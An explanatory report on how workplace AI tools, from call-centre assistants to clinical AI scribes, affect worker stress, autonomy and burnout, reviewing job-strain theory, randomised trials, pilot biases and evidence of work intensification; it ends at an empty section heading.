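# AI at work and workers' wellbeing: what deployment does to stress, autonomy and agency, and what designing with workers and communities can change

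## Wellbeing at work, kinds of workplace AI, and degrees of participation

Worker wellbeing means how people's jobs affect them mentally and physically. Psychologists and epidemiologists studied it long before artificial intelligence (AI) reached ordinary workplaces, and they looked for its causes largely in the job itself: the amount of work, its pace, and how much say workers have in how they do it. AI can change all of these. The term "AI at work" covers both a chatbot that drafts letters for staff and software that times and grades their calls, though the two may affect workers very differently. Researchers, employers and unions disagree about these effects and about whether workers should help design the systems they work with.

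### How researchers measure wellbeing

Most measures of wellbeing at work are questionnaires, and they cover different things. The word "stress" can mean the pressure on a worker or the worker's reaction to it. Karasek (1979), in *Job Demands, Job Decision Latitude, and Mental Strain*, separated the two, calling the pressure "demands" and the symptoms "mental strain". His strain questions covered exhaustion (tiredness in the morning, complete exhaustion in the evening) and depression (nervousness, anxiety, worry, poor sleep). They resembled general distress scales, which researchers first built to screen for psychiatric patients and which can pick up distress from any part of life, including home.

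Job satisfaction is distinct from strain, and one can improve without the other. To measure satisfaction, workers are typically asked whether they would recommend the job to a friend or plan to leave it. An American study that Karasek discusses found that people in higher-status occupations were more satisfied and mentally healthier than others, but more tense about events at work. A rise in satisfaction after an employer introduces AI therefore does not show that stress fell.

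Burnout is lasting exhaustion and detachment caused by work. The most widely used definition, from Christina Maslach and Susan Jackson in 1981, has three parts: emotional exhaustion, a cold distance from the people one serves, and a feeling of achieving little. *Job Demands–Resources Theory* (Bakker, Demerouti and Sanz-Vergel, 2023) cites a count of 13 definitions between 1974 and 2019. The World Health Organization lists burnout as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition. Burnout questionnaires were not designed for diagnosis, so a high score does not establish that someone is ill. Burnout scores also correlate with depression scores at about 0.80, which makes it hard to tell how much of a given score is due to the job.

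The terms autonomy and sense of agency are easy to confuse. Autonomy is how far workers decide the order, pace and method of their work. It is a feature of the job, and outsiders can check it at least roughly. In Karasek's Swedish data, workers' reports of the skill and variety in their jobs, which are closely related to autonomy, correlated at 0.69 with official evaluators' ratings. Sense of agency is the feeling that one's own choices and effort cause what happens at work, and only the worker can report it. Bakker and colleagues use a similar concept, personal resources, for people's sense that they can control and affect their surroundings. Autonomy and sense of agency usually occur together, but not always. An employee who is free to rewrite every AI draft has autonomy, but after sending most of them unchanged she may feel that the result is not her doing. A paramedic following a strict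 protocol has little autonomy but may have no doubt that her effort matters.

### Demands, control and resources

Karasek's model explains why hard work exhausts some people but not others. Executives and assembly-line workers can both have stressful jobs, but executives can usually do something about the pressure. In the model, job demands energise a worker, and "decision latitude" (the authority to make decisions and the chance to use skill) determines whether the worker can turn that energy into action. Otherwise, the energy becomes strain. Jobs with high demands are "high-strain" when latitude is low and "active" when it is high, and people learn in active jobs. Jobs with low demands are "passive" when latitude is low and "low-strain" when it is high.

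Karasek tested the idea on national surveys of working men in Sweden and the United States. He left women out because housework added a second load that blurred the link between job and strain. In the American data, he estimated that 43 percent of men in the most strained tenth of jobs had symptoms of depression, compared with 17 percent in the least strained. For exhaustion, the figures were 34 and 11 percent. The Swedish gradients were similar, and Swedish men in high-strain jobs also took more sick days and used more tranquillisers and sleeping pills. Most of these data come from a single point in time, and people prone to low mood may drift into worse jobs. But the Swedish survey covered the same people in 1968 and 1974, and among 1,926 employed men symptoms tended to rise where demands had grown relative to latitude, which is harder to attribute to fixed personality.

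How exactly demands and control combine has practical consequences. Karasek's simplest formula is a subtraction, in which strain equals demands minus latitude:

S = D − L

Here an extra unit of control removes the same amount of strain however heavy the work is. A buffering formula adds a product term:

S = aD − bL − cDL

If control buffers the effect of demands, each unit of demand does less harm to a worker who has more control, so an employer could leave the workload alone and still prevent much of its harm by giving workers more discretion. If the effects of demands and control merely add up, then, as *How Changes in Psychosocial Job Characteristics Impact Burnout in Nurses* points out, more control is not enough while demands stay high, because the demands still do their full damage. In that case, adding an override button to an AI tool would not reduce the harm done by a raised quota.

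The evidence that job control buffers workers against high demands is weak. Karasek found only moderate signs of an interaction in the strain data, and conceded that his subtractive model is often impossible to distinguish from a simple additive one. *A Person-Centered Approach to the Job Demands–Control Model* reports that ten years later he said the interaction effect was not the model's primary issue. A 2017 review of burnout research, summarised by Bakker and colleagues, judged the evidence on high demands combined with low latitude insufficient. Some of the review's strongest evidence was for job control on its own, with workers who had more of it being less exhausted. Control therefore seems to matter for wellbeing, but it would be rash to rely on it to cancel out overload.

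The job demands–resources model, which Bakker, Demerouti and others developed from 2001 on, widens the list. Job demands are aspects of a job that require sustained effort and so strain the mind or body, such as workload, angry customers or conflicting instructions. Job resources, such as autonomy, feedback and support from colleagues, help people reach their goals, reduce the effect of demands or let people learn. In the model, demands use up energy and over time lead to exhaustion and ill health, while resources increase motivation and work engagement, meaning energy and absorption in the job. A pooled analysis of 57 longitudinal samples, with 37,324 people, broadly supports this. Demands predicted burnout over time, while resources mainly predicted engagement and had a weaker protective link to burnout.

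The model's flexibility suits a new technology because researchers don't have to decide in advance which features of a job count. It also makes the model hard to refute, since a researcher can classify a feature as a demand or a resource after seeing the results. In *Job Demands–Resources Theory*, Bakker and Demerouti (2024) consider, among other questions, whether a resource can itself be a demand, which comes up constantly with workplace AI.

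### One call centre, two designs

Call centres are a useful example because they adopted both helpful and controlling software early. Suppose a centre installs a language model that listens to each call and suggests an answer. At first, agents may use the suggestion, change it or ignore it. A year later, management makes the suggested wording compulsory and has the software score every call for compliance, without changing the underlying language model. The table applies the job demands–resources model to the two arrangements.

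| Part of the job | The agent may ignore the suggestion | The agent must follow the script, and software scores compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an answer | Less searching, typing and memorising, so a demand falls | The same relief |
| Errors by the AI | The agent must spot and correct them, a new demand | The agent spots them and must choose between the caller and the score, a conflict of demands |
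| Method and wording | Still the agent's choice, so a resource survives | Fixed in advance, so the resource is gone |
| Feedback | Hints the agent can weigh, a resource | A grade that may affect pay or employment, a demand |

In Karasek's terms the job slides from "active" towards "high-strain" without a single extra call.

Real deployments resemble both columns. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 5,940 first-year customer-service agents at the Chinese retailer Alibaba. A lottery gave about half of them an assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and suggested a solution. Agents could send the text with one click, edit it or disregard it. They used a suggestion in only 21.5 percent of chats. Of those with access, 17.9 percent never used the tool and 6.2 percent used it every time. The main outcomes were speed, customer ratings and repeat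 contacts, which don't measure the agents' own stress.

Optional tools have drawbacks too. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*, interviewed 13 workers at a power company's call centre in China. The assistant's live transcript left them less to type and remember, and one agent whose headset failed continued the call by reading the caller's words on screen. But the software also split up phone numbers, had trouble with dialects and filled forms with wordy text that staff had to cut down to the company's standard terms. It flagged callers as upset when they were only loud. Most agents ignored those flags, but in a centre that graded staff on their callers' predicted mood, a false flag could cost someone a bonus.

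*AI and Job Quality*, from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that studies the technology's social effects, has the most direct testimony on what changes when workers must follow AI advice. Among customer-service workers who had caught the AI in mistakes, those free to use their own judgment on calls and in chats felt more autonomy and more control over the quality of their service than those who were not. Workers whose employers used automated call assessments for coaching could put a remark in context and decide whether to act on it, but when the assessments fed into performance evaluations, that context tended to be lost and the result felt arbitrary. These are workers' own accounts, from workplaces that may have differed in other ways, so they support the table but don't prove it. An article on the news site Portside also describes compulsory systems that record calls and often fail workers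 for leaving the script.

### Assistants, algorithmic managers and the fear of replacement

AI assistants, such as chatbots, coding agents and systems that write up doctors' notes, are optional tools that workers use to do their tasks. Algorithmic management is compulsory software that does part of a manager's job by assigning, monitoring or evaluating work. It began on gig platforms, and the German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung reports that it is now spreading to offices and restaurants. The two differ less in their technology than in who acts on the output and what happens to a worker who disregards it. A single product can be both. For example, an assistant that logs how often staff accept its advice is also partly a management tool.

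Few studies examine that boundary. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) reviewed 120 papers, most of them on "Industry 5.0", a programme for human-centred technology. It found that 87 dealt with the psychosocial side of work and only 14 had direct evidence on who has the authority to decide.

Fear of losing one's job to AI is distinct from the effects of working with it. A translator who has never used a chatbot can worry about being replaced, while a warehouse worker may feel secure even though software sets their pace all day. In the job demands–resources model, job insecurity is a demand in its own right, and Bakker and colleagues report limited evidence that it raises the risk of exhaustion. Karasek's Swedish index of demands also correlated with the expectation of losing one's job, so a survey that finds AI users under more pressure may partly be measuring their fear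 of job loss.

Many population studies cannot detect any of this because they rely on AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or assist. Exposure can differ from actual use. At Alibaba, even agents who had the tool on their screens often did not use it.

### Two senses of resilience

Worker resilience is a worker's capacity to keep or regain wellbeing and livelihood when work changes. Writers on the subject agree on little else, and they locate this capacity in two places.

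Resilience can be found in the person or in the job and the organisation around it. *Hope, resilience and grit* defines it as an individual's ability to maintain or restore psychological wellbeing after adversity, and cites studies that link it to lower burnout. On this view, an employer helps by training people to cope. Galy, Chênevert and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a new conceptualization of resilience at work as a meta-construct?*, treat resilience as a resource that teams as well as individuals can have. Someone with a decent manager, time to learn and a say over the schedule will recover from a bad software rollout faster than an equally tough colleague who has none of these.

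Bakker and colleagues combine the two senses of resilience. They class it as a personal resource and hold that personal and job resources strengthen each other. In one longitudinal study, confident and optimistic employees later reported more autonomy and feedback, and better job resources in turn raised confidence and optimism. The choice of definition can also affect who is blamed for strain. *A Qualitative Analysis of the Mental Health Training and Educational Needs*, a study of Canadian firefighters, paramedics and emergency communicators, reports the complaint that under current definitions, individuals are inadvertently blamed for lacking resilience when the strain comes from the organisation.

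### From being consulted to being in charge

If the design of a system decides whether it helps or harms, it matters who designs it. The usual starting point for thinking about shared decisions is Sherry Arnstein's 1969 article "A Ladder of Citizen Participation", which came out of city planning. Its eight rungs run from manipulation, where officials stage participation to win assent, up to citizen control. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, adapt the idea to AI with four modes. In the call centre they might look like this:

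- Consult: management surveys agents on which kinds of suggestion they prefer.
- Include: agents debate options that management has drawn up, such as weekly or monthly scoring.
- Collaborate: agents and engineers draft rival designs together, and management picks one.
- Own: agents settle how the decision gets made as well as its outcome, including whether software should score calls at all.

Ordinary user testing involves little participation. Designers ask people what they need, build something, and watch them try it. A usability test can establish that agents understand the compliance score, but it doesn't let them challenge whether the score should exist. In participatory design, the people who will use a system or feel its effects help design it and share in the decisions. This approach grew out of labour unions' wish for a say in how computers entered the workplace, and *From Fitting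 Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) describes it as a political stance as well as a method. Community-engaged design involves people earlier, making a community, often an underserved one, a partner from the choice of problem onward.

Most AI projects that call themselves participatory stay near the bottom of this range. Delgado and colleagues examined 80 and found that all of them let participants shape the user interface, while eight allowed input into the model itself, such as which features it used. Only 18 met the same participants more than once. None let participants rule out AI, partly because the sample included only AI projects. In research, *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research*, by Kauffman, Salim Wagner and colleagues, describes a method closer to ownership, in which workers in the AI industry act as community researchers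 and shape the design, interpretation and framing of studies about their own labour.

Delgado and colleagues distinguish instrumental and normative reasons for wanting participation. The instrumental reason is that it produces better systems or happier workers, a claim that evidence can count against. The normative reason is that people deserve a say in what governs their day, even if participation doesn't change their stress scores.

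### The two disputed questions

The first dispute is over how AI affects workers. Optimists say AI assistants remove tedious tasks. Others reply that employers, or workers themselves, soon fill the freed time with more work, which researchers call work intensification. A third group thinks the main source of harm is software that manages people, rather than assistants. The effect on workers depends largely on whether demands fall once a tool is in regular use and whether workers keep control over how they use it.

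The second dispute is over how to make things better for workers. Some would help workers cope better. Others would involve workers in designing the tools, or start with the communities that technology has served worst. Trade unionists and many labour scholars doubt that taking part in design workshops changes much unless workers can also refuse the tools, so they favour collective bargaining and law.

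## The case that AI tools relieve workers

Optimists about AI at work start from the old complaint that skilled people spend much of the day on chores that need little of their skill. Their best example is medicine. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, reports that American physicians average 2.3 hours of documentation for every 8 hours of patient care, and that time spent on electronic records, particularly outside working hours, is linked to burnout. Optimists argue that if software takes over such chores and leaves the judgement to workers, the demands on workers fall and they give up nothing in return.

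People who argue that AI tools relieve workers point most often to the AI scribe. It records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts a note for the medical record, which the doctor then checks, edits and signs. Several hospitals have run randomised trials of scribes that measured staff wellbeing among other outcomes, which few employers have done for any other kind of AI.

### Relief without much time saved

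A doctor without an AI scribe can type while the patient talks, which divides her attention, or memorise the details and write them up later, perhaps after seeing several more patients. An AI scribe spares her the typing and memorising, but she has to check its draft for errors, so the time per note may hardly change. Correcting a mostly accurate draft can still be less tiring than writing one from memory in the evening. Researchers try to measure this difference with task-load questionnaires, which ask how mentally demanding, rushed and effortful the work felt.

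In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan and Heng, 2026), five trained observers used a standard timing method to study nine clinicians at a Singapore medical centre during 169 consultations, some with a scribe and some without. With the scribe, documentation took 4.5 minutes per patient instead of 5.3, and the share of time in eye contact rose from about 70 to 77 percent. Neither the consultation nor the total time per patient became significantly shorter. The study did not measure the clinicians' stress, but the result fits what other doctors report. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, one physician was glad to talk with patients without dividing attention, while another called the tool "far less time-saving than I had anticipated".

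A pilot at Stanford found an even wider gap between effort saved and time saved. For ten weeks, software drafted summaries of patients' hospital stays overnight and emailed them to the ward's doctors, who could use, edit or ignore them. TechTarget reports that more than 65 percent of the doctors thought they were saving time, and nearly a third put the saving above 15 minutes per summary. The measured saving averaged 2.9 minutes, a difference that could have been due to chance. The researchers concluded that the main benefit was a lighter mental load. However, only ten doctors answered the survey, and three of them reported a heavier load and two had higher burnout scores.

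### What the randomised trials found

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac and colleagues, 2025) reports the first large test at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The two-month trial randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to one of two commercial scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to a control group that worked as usual. Physicians used DAX in 33.5 percent of their visits and Nabla in 29.5 percent. Compared with the control group, Nabla users spent 9.5 percent less time on notes. DAX users spent 1.7 percent less, a difference that was not statistically significant.

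Wellbeing improved in both groups. On a task-load scale from 0 to 400, scores fell by about 40 points with DAX and 32 with Nabla relative to the control group. Work exhaustion, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 0.32 with DAX and 0.23 with Nabla, and a broader 40-point measure of burnout and working conditions improved by nearly three points with either tool. The gains in task load and exhaustion were clearer with DAX, even though it saved no measurable time. For Nabla, the margins of error on both scores just included zero. The differences between the tools are too small to rank them, but they give no sign that relief depended on the time saved. The researchers designed the trial around note time and treated the wellbeing scores as secondary outcomes that larger trials should confirm.

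A second *NEJM AI* trial made wellbeing the main outcome. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026), 66 practitioners at UW Health in Wisconsin, 48 of them physicians, received a scribe made by Abridge. Each was randomly assigned to start in week 1, 7 or 13 of the 24-week study, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. This design helps with recruitment because everyone eventually gets the tool, but the researchers have to separate the tool's effect from anything else that changed over those months.

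The team measured professional fulfilment and a burnout score that combined exhaustion with detachment from patients and colleagues. The burnout score fell by 0.44 points on a scale from 1 to 5, and the share of practitioners with high exhaustion fell from 56.1 to 35.4 percent. Fulfilment rose by 0.14 points, with a p-value of 0.04, according to *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review of the field. That missed the study's threshold of 0.025, which the researchers had set by splitting the usual 0.05 between their two main outcomes, since testing two outcomes gives two chances of a lucky result. The scribe therefore made work less draining without clearly making it more rewarding, as the job demands–resources model predicts for a tool that removes a demand and adds no resource.

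The Wisconsin practitioners also spent about 20 minutes less on notes per eight-hour day. The effect on evening work is less certain. In the first analysis, they saved about half an hour a day, but the way the team processed the computer logs had produced some extreme values. Once the researchers dropped the top 3 percent of observations, the saving shrank to about 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant. Nearly all of the ten participants interviewed said they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if UW Health took the scribe away.

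Larger studies followed in 2026, though none is conclusive. At Duke University, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) had 160 volunteers try two scribes in random order (*Comparing ambient scribes*). Burnout scores fell with both, and after-hours work hardly changed. One product saved about three more minutes a day on notes than the other. Because every participant used a scribe throughout, the trial compares the two products fairly but provides only weak evidence on whether using a scribe is better than working without one.

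Rotenstein and colleagues had by far the largest sample, 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems, of whom 1,809 had adopted an AI scribe. They compared changes in working time between adopters and non-adopters. Adopters spent 16 minutes less on documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient care, about 10 percent, but only 13 minutes less on the electronic record as a whole. After-hours work did not change significantly. The study was not randomised and did not measure burnout. Its senior author, Rebecca Mishuris, told RheumNow that time savings this small probably could not fully explain the fall in burnout that other studies had found.

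Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, combined the UCLA and Wisconsin trials with a study of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, and found that exhaustion fell by an average of 0.35 points. They estimated that if another hospital introduced such a tool, exhaustion there might fall by as much as 1.03 points or rise by as much as 0.33. They rated the certainty of the evidence on burnout as low.

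### Why pilots report dramatic drops in burnout

The most widely circulated figures come from pilots that surveyed doctors before and after they received an AI scribe, with no comparison group. Olson and colleagues (2025) report in *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* that burnout among 263 clinicians in six health systems fell from 51.9 to 38.8 percent in 30 days. Jacqueline You and colleagues report in *Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout* that burnout fell from 50.6 to 29.4 percent in 42 days at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston.

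In the Boston pilot, Mass General Brigham enrolled 873 clinicians, according to HealthDay's *Ambient documentation technology helps to reduce clinician burnout* (2025), but the 21-percentage-point drop in burnout is based on about 265 of them. In that group, the number with burnout fell by 56. If burnout had stayed the same among everyone else, the drop across the whole pilot would have been about 6 percentage points. Nobody knows whether burnout changed among the others, but people who gave up on the scribe had less reason to fill in a survey about it. At Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, which took part in the same study, 62 of 557 enrolled clinicians reported how much they had used the scribe.

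Who joins a pilot affects its results as much as who answers the survey. *Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians* describes a pilot at Sutter Health in California, which picked 100 clinicians, including clinical leaders and enthusiasts for medical software. Gong and colleagues add that Sutter is an investor in Abridge, whose scribe it was testing. Keen users try harder to make a tool work and are more forgiving of its errors. Volunteers may also sign up when their paperwork is at its worst, and people at a low point tend to feel somewhat better a month later whatever their employer does. With a control group, the researchers could measure that recovery and subtract it.

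Percentages also make modest changes look large. Burnout surveys usually count how many people score above a cut-off, so if many score just above it, a small drop in the average moves many of them below it. This happened in the Wisconsin trial, where the average burnout score fell by less than half a point but the share of highly exhausted staff fell by 21 percentage points. The pilots and the trials therefore disagree less than their headline figures suggest, and the average change is the better guide to how much an individual doctor gains.

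Some pilots find no relief from burnout. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, published in June 2026, doctors saved 13.6 minutes a day on notes and believed they were saving hours a week, but their burnout did not change significantly.

### Evidence from other work

Outside medicine, there is less evidence on how AI tools make workers feel. In the best-known experiment, reported in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) gave real product-development problems to 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble. They randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without generative AI. Those with AI reported more excitement and energy, and less anxiety and frustration, than those without it. Even for people working alone, AI seemed to provide some of the enjoyment that people often get from working with a colleague.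 But the exercise lasted a day, the tool was a novelty, and nobody's workload depended on the outcome. The experiment is good evidence that working with AI can be pleasant, but we can learn little from it about exhaustion after a year of such work.

In customer support, an AI assistant can reduce workers' exposure to other people's anger, a demand that clinic studies rarely consider. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), followed more than 5,000 support agents as their company introduced software that suggested replies during chats. Agents resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour, and novices gained the most. Customers also became more polite and asked for a manager less often. This is plausibly a relief for new agents, who would otherwise be searching for an answer while the customer loses patience. As in the Alibaba experiment, however, the main outcomes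 were about performance, so the effect on agents' stress is an inference.

### Expectations

Doctors inevitably know whether they have a scribe, so everyone who reported on their wellbeing in these trials may have felt grateful for the tool or disappointed to go without it. Another UCLA trial, summarised in Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026), shows how much this could matter. Chin and colleagues randomly gave some of 284 outpatient clinicians a tool that summarised patients' charts, and followed everyone for 90 days. Task load fell by 27 points out of 400 and exhaustion by 0.24 points, even though clinicians opened or otherwise interacted with only 14.2 percent of the summaries and the tool saved just 1.2 seconds per charting session. More than half of its users raised concerns about errors or other limitations, and far more of them would have warned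 colleagues off it than recommended it.

Those gains are almost the same size as the gains with Nabla, which wrote whole notes. Part of the reason may be that a good summary of a complicated patient's history, used only when needed, removes a good deal of worry in very little time. But it is hard to believe that a tool most clinicians ignored helped them as much as one that took over the chore they hated most. More likely, some of the improvement in both trials came from the experience of being offered help, or from disappointment in the control groups. The Wisconsin result is harder to attribute to those effects. Practitioners there used the scribe for a median of 71 percent of notes, over twice the rate at UCLA, and their burnout scores fell further, as one would expect if the software itself caused the improvement.

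The trials also lasted only two to six months, whereas burnout is by definition lasting. In the Wisconsin trial the benefit held steady throughout, which is evidence against a honeymoon effect. But in the chart-summary trial, the share of summaries that clinicians used fell by half between the first month and the third. Afshar and Baumann also point out that the vendor can change a scribe at any time without telling the hospital, so a trial's results may not apply to the version doctors are using a year later.

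### Autonomy and extra patients

The doctors in these studies were unusually free to leave the scribe off, rewrite its draft or delete it, and the Wisconsin trial admitted only people willing to use one. Their experience is therefore weak evidence about workers whose employers require them to use a tool.

Even among clinicians, relief depends on whether the tool takes a task away. Gong and colleagues describe an AI system that warned emergency staff of possible sepsis in children. Workload scores rose from 43 to 57 after its introduction because each alert was one more thing to check. When radiologists at a German hospital used AI to help read prostate scans, reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes and their workload did not fall. AI scribes can also pass work on to others. Wong (2026) reports in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* that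 notes grew longer as writing them became quicker, and another doctor or nurse has to read them.

The studies leave out some of the workers who lose out. As UW Health extended its AI scribe to more than 500 practitioners, the number who relied on remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35, and the health system's costs fell by $4.4 million. The burnout surveys went to the practitioners, but not to the scribes who had typed their notes.

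The most serious threat to the optimists' case is that employers will fill the time AI tools free. So far, this has happened only a little. In the five health systems that Rotenstein and colleagues studied, clinicians who adopted AI scribes saw about half a patient more per week, an increase of 1.7 percent. Senior physicians' visits barely changed, while nurse practitioners and physician assistants saw nearly two more patients a week. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants still saved time, cutting their after-hours work by about 20 minutes per eight scheduled hours, but more of their gain went back into the schedule than was the case for senior physicians.

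Several researchers expect growing pressure on doctors to see more patients as hospitals look for a return on what they pay for the software. According to epocrates, the Stanford team warned that the benefit could disappear if managers responded by demanding higher patient numbers. The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* quotes a similar warning about health systems that count on extra visits to justify the cost. None of the five systems in the large American study required clinicians to book more patients in exchange for a scribe. Doctors reported relief under that arrangement, and no trial has yet measured how much of it would remain if employers raised patient quotas.

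## The case that AI tools intensify work

Doctors with AI scribes largely kept the time the tools saved them, but critics of workplace AI doubt that many other workers will. They argue that people take on more tasks when a task becomes faster, and that checking a machine's output can be more tiring than doing the work.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose an analyst writes eight reports a day at an hour each. An AI assistant cuts each report from 60 minutes to 40, so the same eight take five hours and 20 minutes. If she now writes 12, she is back to eight hours, and at 14 she works nine hours and 20 minutes. Her working time T is the number of tasks n multiplied by the time per task t:

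T = n × t

If a tool cuts the time per task by a share s, the saving disappears once the number of tasks rises by s/(1 − s). That is 50 percent more tasks for a tool that saves a third of the time, but only 11 percent more for one that saves a tenth, so small savings are easy to lose. Hours are only part of the load. If the analyst goes from eight reports to 12, her day is as long as before, but she has four more subjects to get into and four more drafts to check.

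Some evidence suggests that workloads do rise when people use AI tools. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) cites Danish research in which chatbot users put most of the time they saved into other work rather than leisure. About 8 percent of them had entirely new tasks because of AI, and the share was 17 percent where employers actively promoted it. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) reports a survey of public employees in several countries. Around 80 percent of users thought generative AI had made them more productive, and around 30 percent said their employers now expected more of them. In South Africa more than half reported higher expectations, compared with fewer than 20 percent in Britain, the European Union and the United States.

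Most employers expect workers to fill saved time with other work, so doing so does not by itself prove that jobs became harder. The amount of work does not always rise, either. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which workers with access to Microsoft's Copilot assistant spent less time on email, but the number and mix of their tasks did not change.

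### A company where nobody had to use AI

The best-known account of intensification comes from Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, who studied an American technology company with about 200 employees. According to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*, from April to December 2025 they observed staff there two days a week and interviewed about 40 people from engineering, product, design and other departments. The company offered AI tools widely but did not require anyone to use them. Ye told Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school that she and Ranganathan had started without a hypothesis about whether AI would reduce or increase work.

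They saw work grow in three ways. First, its scope widened as people took on tasks that a colleague would once have done or that nobody would have attempted. For instance, a product manager who can't program might have an AI tool build a prototype instead of waiting for an engineer. This adds to the manager's work, and may add to the engineer's if the prototype then needs fixing.

Work also spread into breaks. Starting a task used to take some effort, which discouraged people from doing it at lunch. Writing a prompt takes seconds, so employees sent prompts over lunch, before meetings and in the evening when an idea came to them. Few would have called this overtime, but their workdays lost their natural stopping points.

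Third, people began keeping several tasks going at once and had to check on each one. The developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the researchers' examples in *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*: programmers wrote code by hand while an AI tool generated another version, ran several agents in parallel, or revived jobs they had long put off because AI could do them in the background.

Much of this felt good at the time, and employees described momentum and a sense that they could do more. But looking back on their work as a whole, some said they felt busier, more stretched or less able to switch off. Ye thinks a cycle can follow, in which extra output becomes the new standard and people have to do still more to stand out.

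The study is awkward for optimists because nobody had to use the tools. These employees had what Karasek would call active jobs, with high demands and plenty of control, and they used their control to take on more work. If the same thing happens elsewhere, making AI optional will not be enough to protect people from overload. The choice may also become less free over time, since people who don't use the tools will look slow once colleagues have raised the standard. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that more employers are making AI use compulsory and that some count it in performance reviews.

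Still, this was one company, in an industry where many people enjoy new tools. Its work was also unusually open-ended, because a software firm can always build another feature, whereas a call centre can only answer the calls that come in. The researchers had no comparison group, so a demanding product launch in the same months could have had similar effects. Some press reports also go further than Ye. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, writes that the heavier workload led to more burnout, but Ye describes a study based on observation and interviews, which can't measure a change in burnout.

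Other software workers gave similar but more mixed accounts. Participants in *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026), a preliminary study, described extra work assessing and finishing the output of AI tools, and code that was harder to understand and maintain. Some blamed changed expectations and responsibilities at work more than the tools. Others reported no difficulty, and one said that AI "has actually made my work much easier."

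### Longer days in exposed occupations

Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, examined whether working days have become longer more generally, using the American Time Use Survey, in which people account for the previous day in 15-minute steps. Their main sample has 124,385 people from 2004 to 2023. It excludes the technology sector because the economists were interested in industries that use AI rather than invent it, so its workers are very different from those at the company Ranganathan and Ye studied.

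The survey doesn't ask about AI, so Jiang and colleagues estimated each occupation's exposure to it. They took the most-cited 1 percent of AI patents granted in the United States each year and had a GPT model score, from 1 to 10, how closely each patent matched the official description of an occupation's tasks. They ranked occupations by adding up five years of scores. Information-systems managers and operations research analysts came near the top, and dancers, barbers and meat packers at the bottom. To study the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, they used an existing measure of how much the chatbot could help with an occupation's tasks.

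They then compared an occupation a quarter of the way up the ranking with one three-quarters of the way up. Between 2022 and 2023, people in the more exposed occupation gained 3.75 hours of work a week relative to the other and lost 3.85 hours of leisure. Over the full two decades, the same difference in exposure was associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week. Some of that gap reflects lasting differences between occupations that have nothing to do with AI. When they controlled for those differences and looked at how hours changed as an occupation's exposure grew, the figure fell to 1.15 hours.

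Most of the leisure people gave up was time spent relaxing, socialising or travelling, while their screen time hardly changed. After ChatGPT's release, the researchers found that working hours rose only in occupations where people had averaged under 45 hours a week in 2021.

Jiang and colleagues propose three reasons why AI might lengthen the working day:

- **Higher productivity.** If an hour of work produces more, both employer and worker have more to gain from adding one. Hours did rise most in occupations where AI complemented people's work instead of replacing it, by 2.8 hours a week for the same step up the ranking. Hourly wages rose there too.
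- **Cheaper monitoring.** Software that shows how much people are working makes it easier to reward effort and to notice its absence. After the shift to remote work in 2020, employees whose jobs could be done from home worked 2.2 hours more a week if AI surveillance suited their occupation well than if it suited it poorly. Self-employed people, who have no boss to watch them, showed no such difference.
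- **Weaker outside options.** Workers who could easily leave can insist on taking some of the gain as free time. Where vacancies were most plentiful relative to jobs, the rise in hours that went with AI was 2.9 hours smaller, about as large as the average rise itself.

The third explanation matters most for the dispute over remedies because it implies that the same technology lengthens the working day for some workers and not others, depending on their bargaining power. The economists also suspected that people might be working longer because they feared for their jobs or were covering for laid-off colleagues, but they found little sign of either before 2024.

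Longer hours could still leave people better off if the higher pay made them happier. To check, the team used 2.6 million employee reviews from the website Glassdoor. The same increase in exposure was associated with a drop of 0.026 points in overall satisfaction and 0.025 in ratings of work-life balance, both on a five-point scale. Few people would notice changes that small, but they are evidence against the idea that AI has made exposed jobs more pleasant.

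The 3.75-hour figure is hard to take at face value as an effect of ChatGPT. The data show which occupations could use the chatbot, but not who used it. If the share of people using it in 2023 was 33 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupation than in the less exposed one, and only users' hours changed, each user would have had to work about 11 more hours a week. Employers' expectations might have lengthened the day for non-users too, but other changes in office work in those two years, such as shifts in remote working, could also explain part of the increase. The 1.15-hour figure is more believable, but it mostly reflects older kinds of AI, for handling data, images, speech and security, so it is weak evidence about the assistants people use now.

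### The strain of checking AI's work

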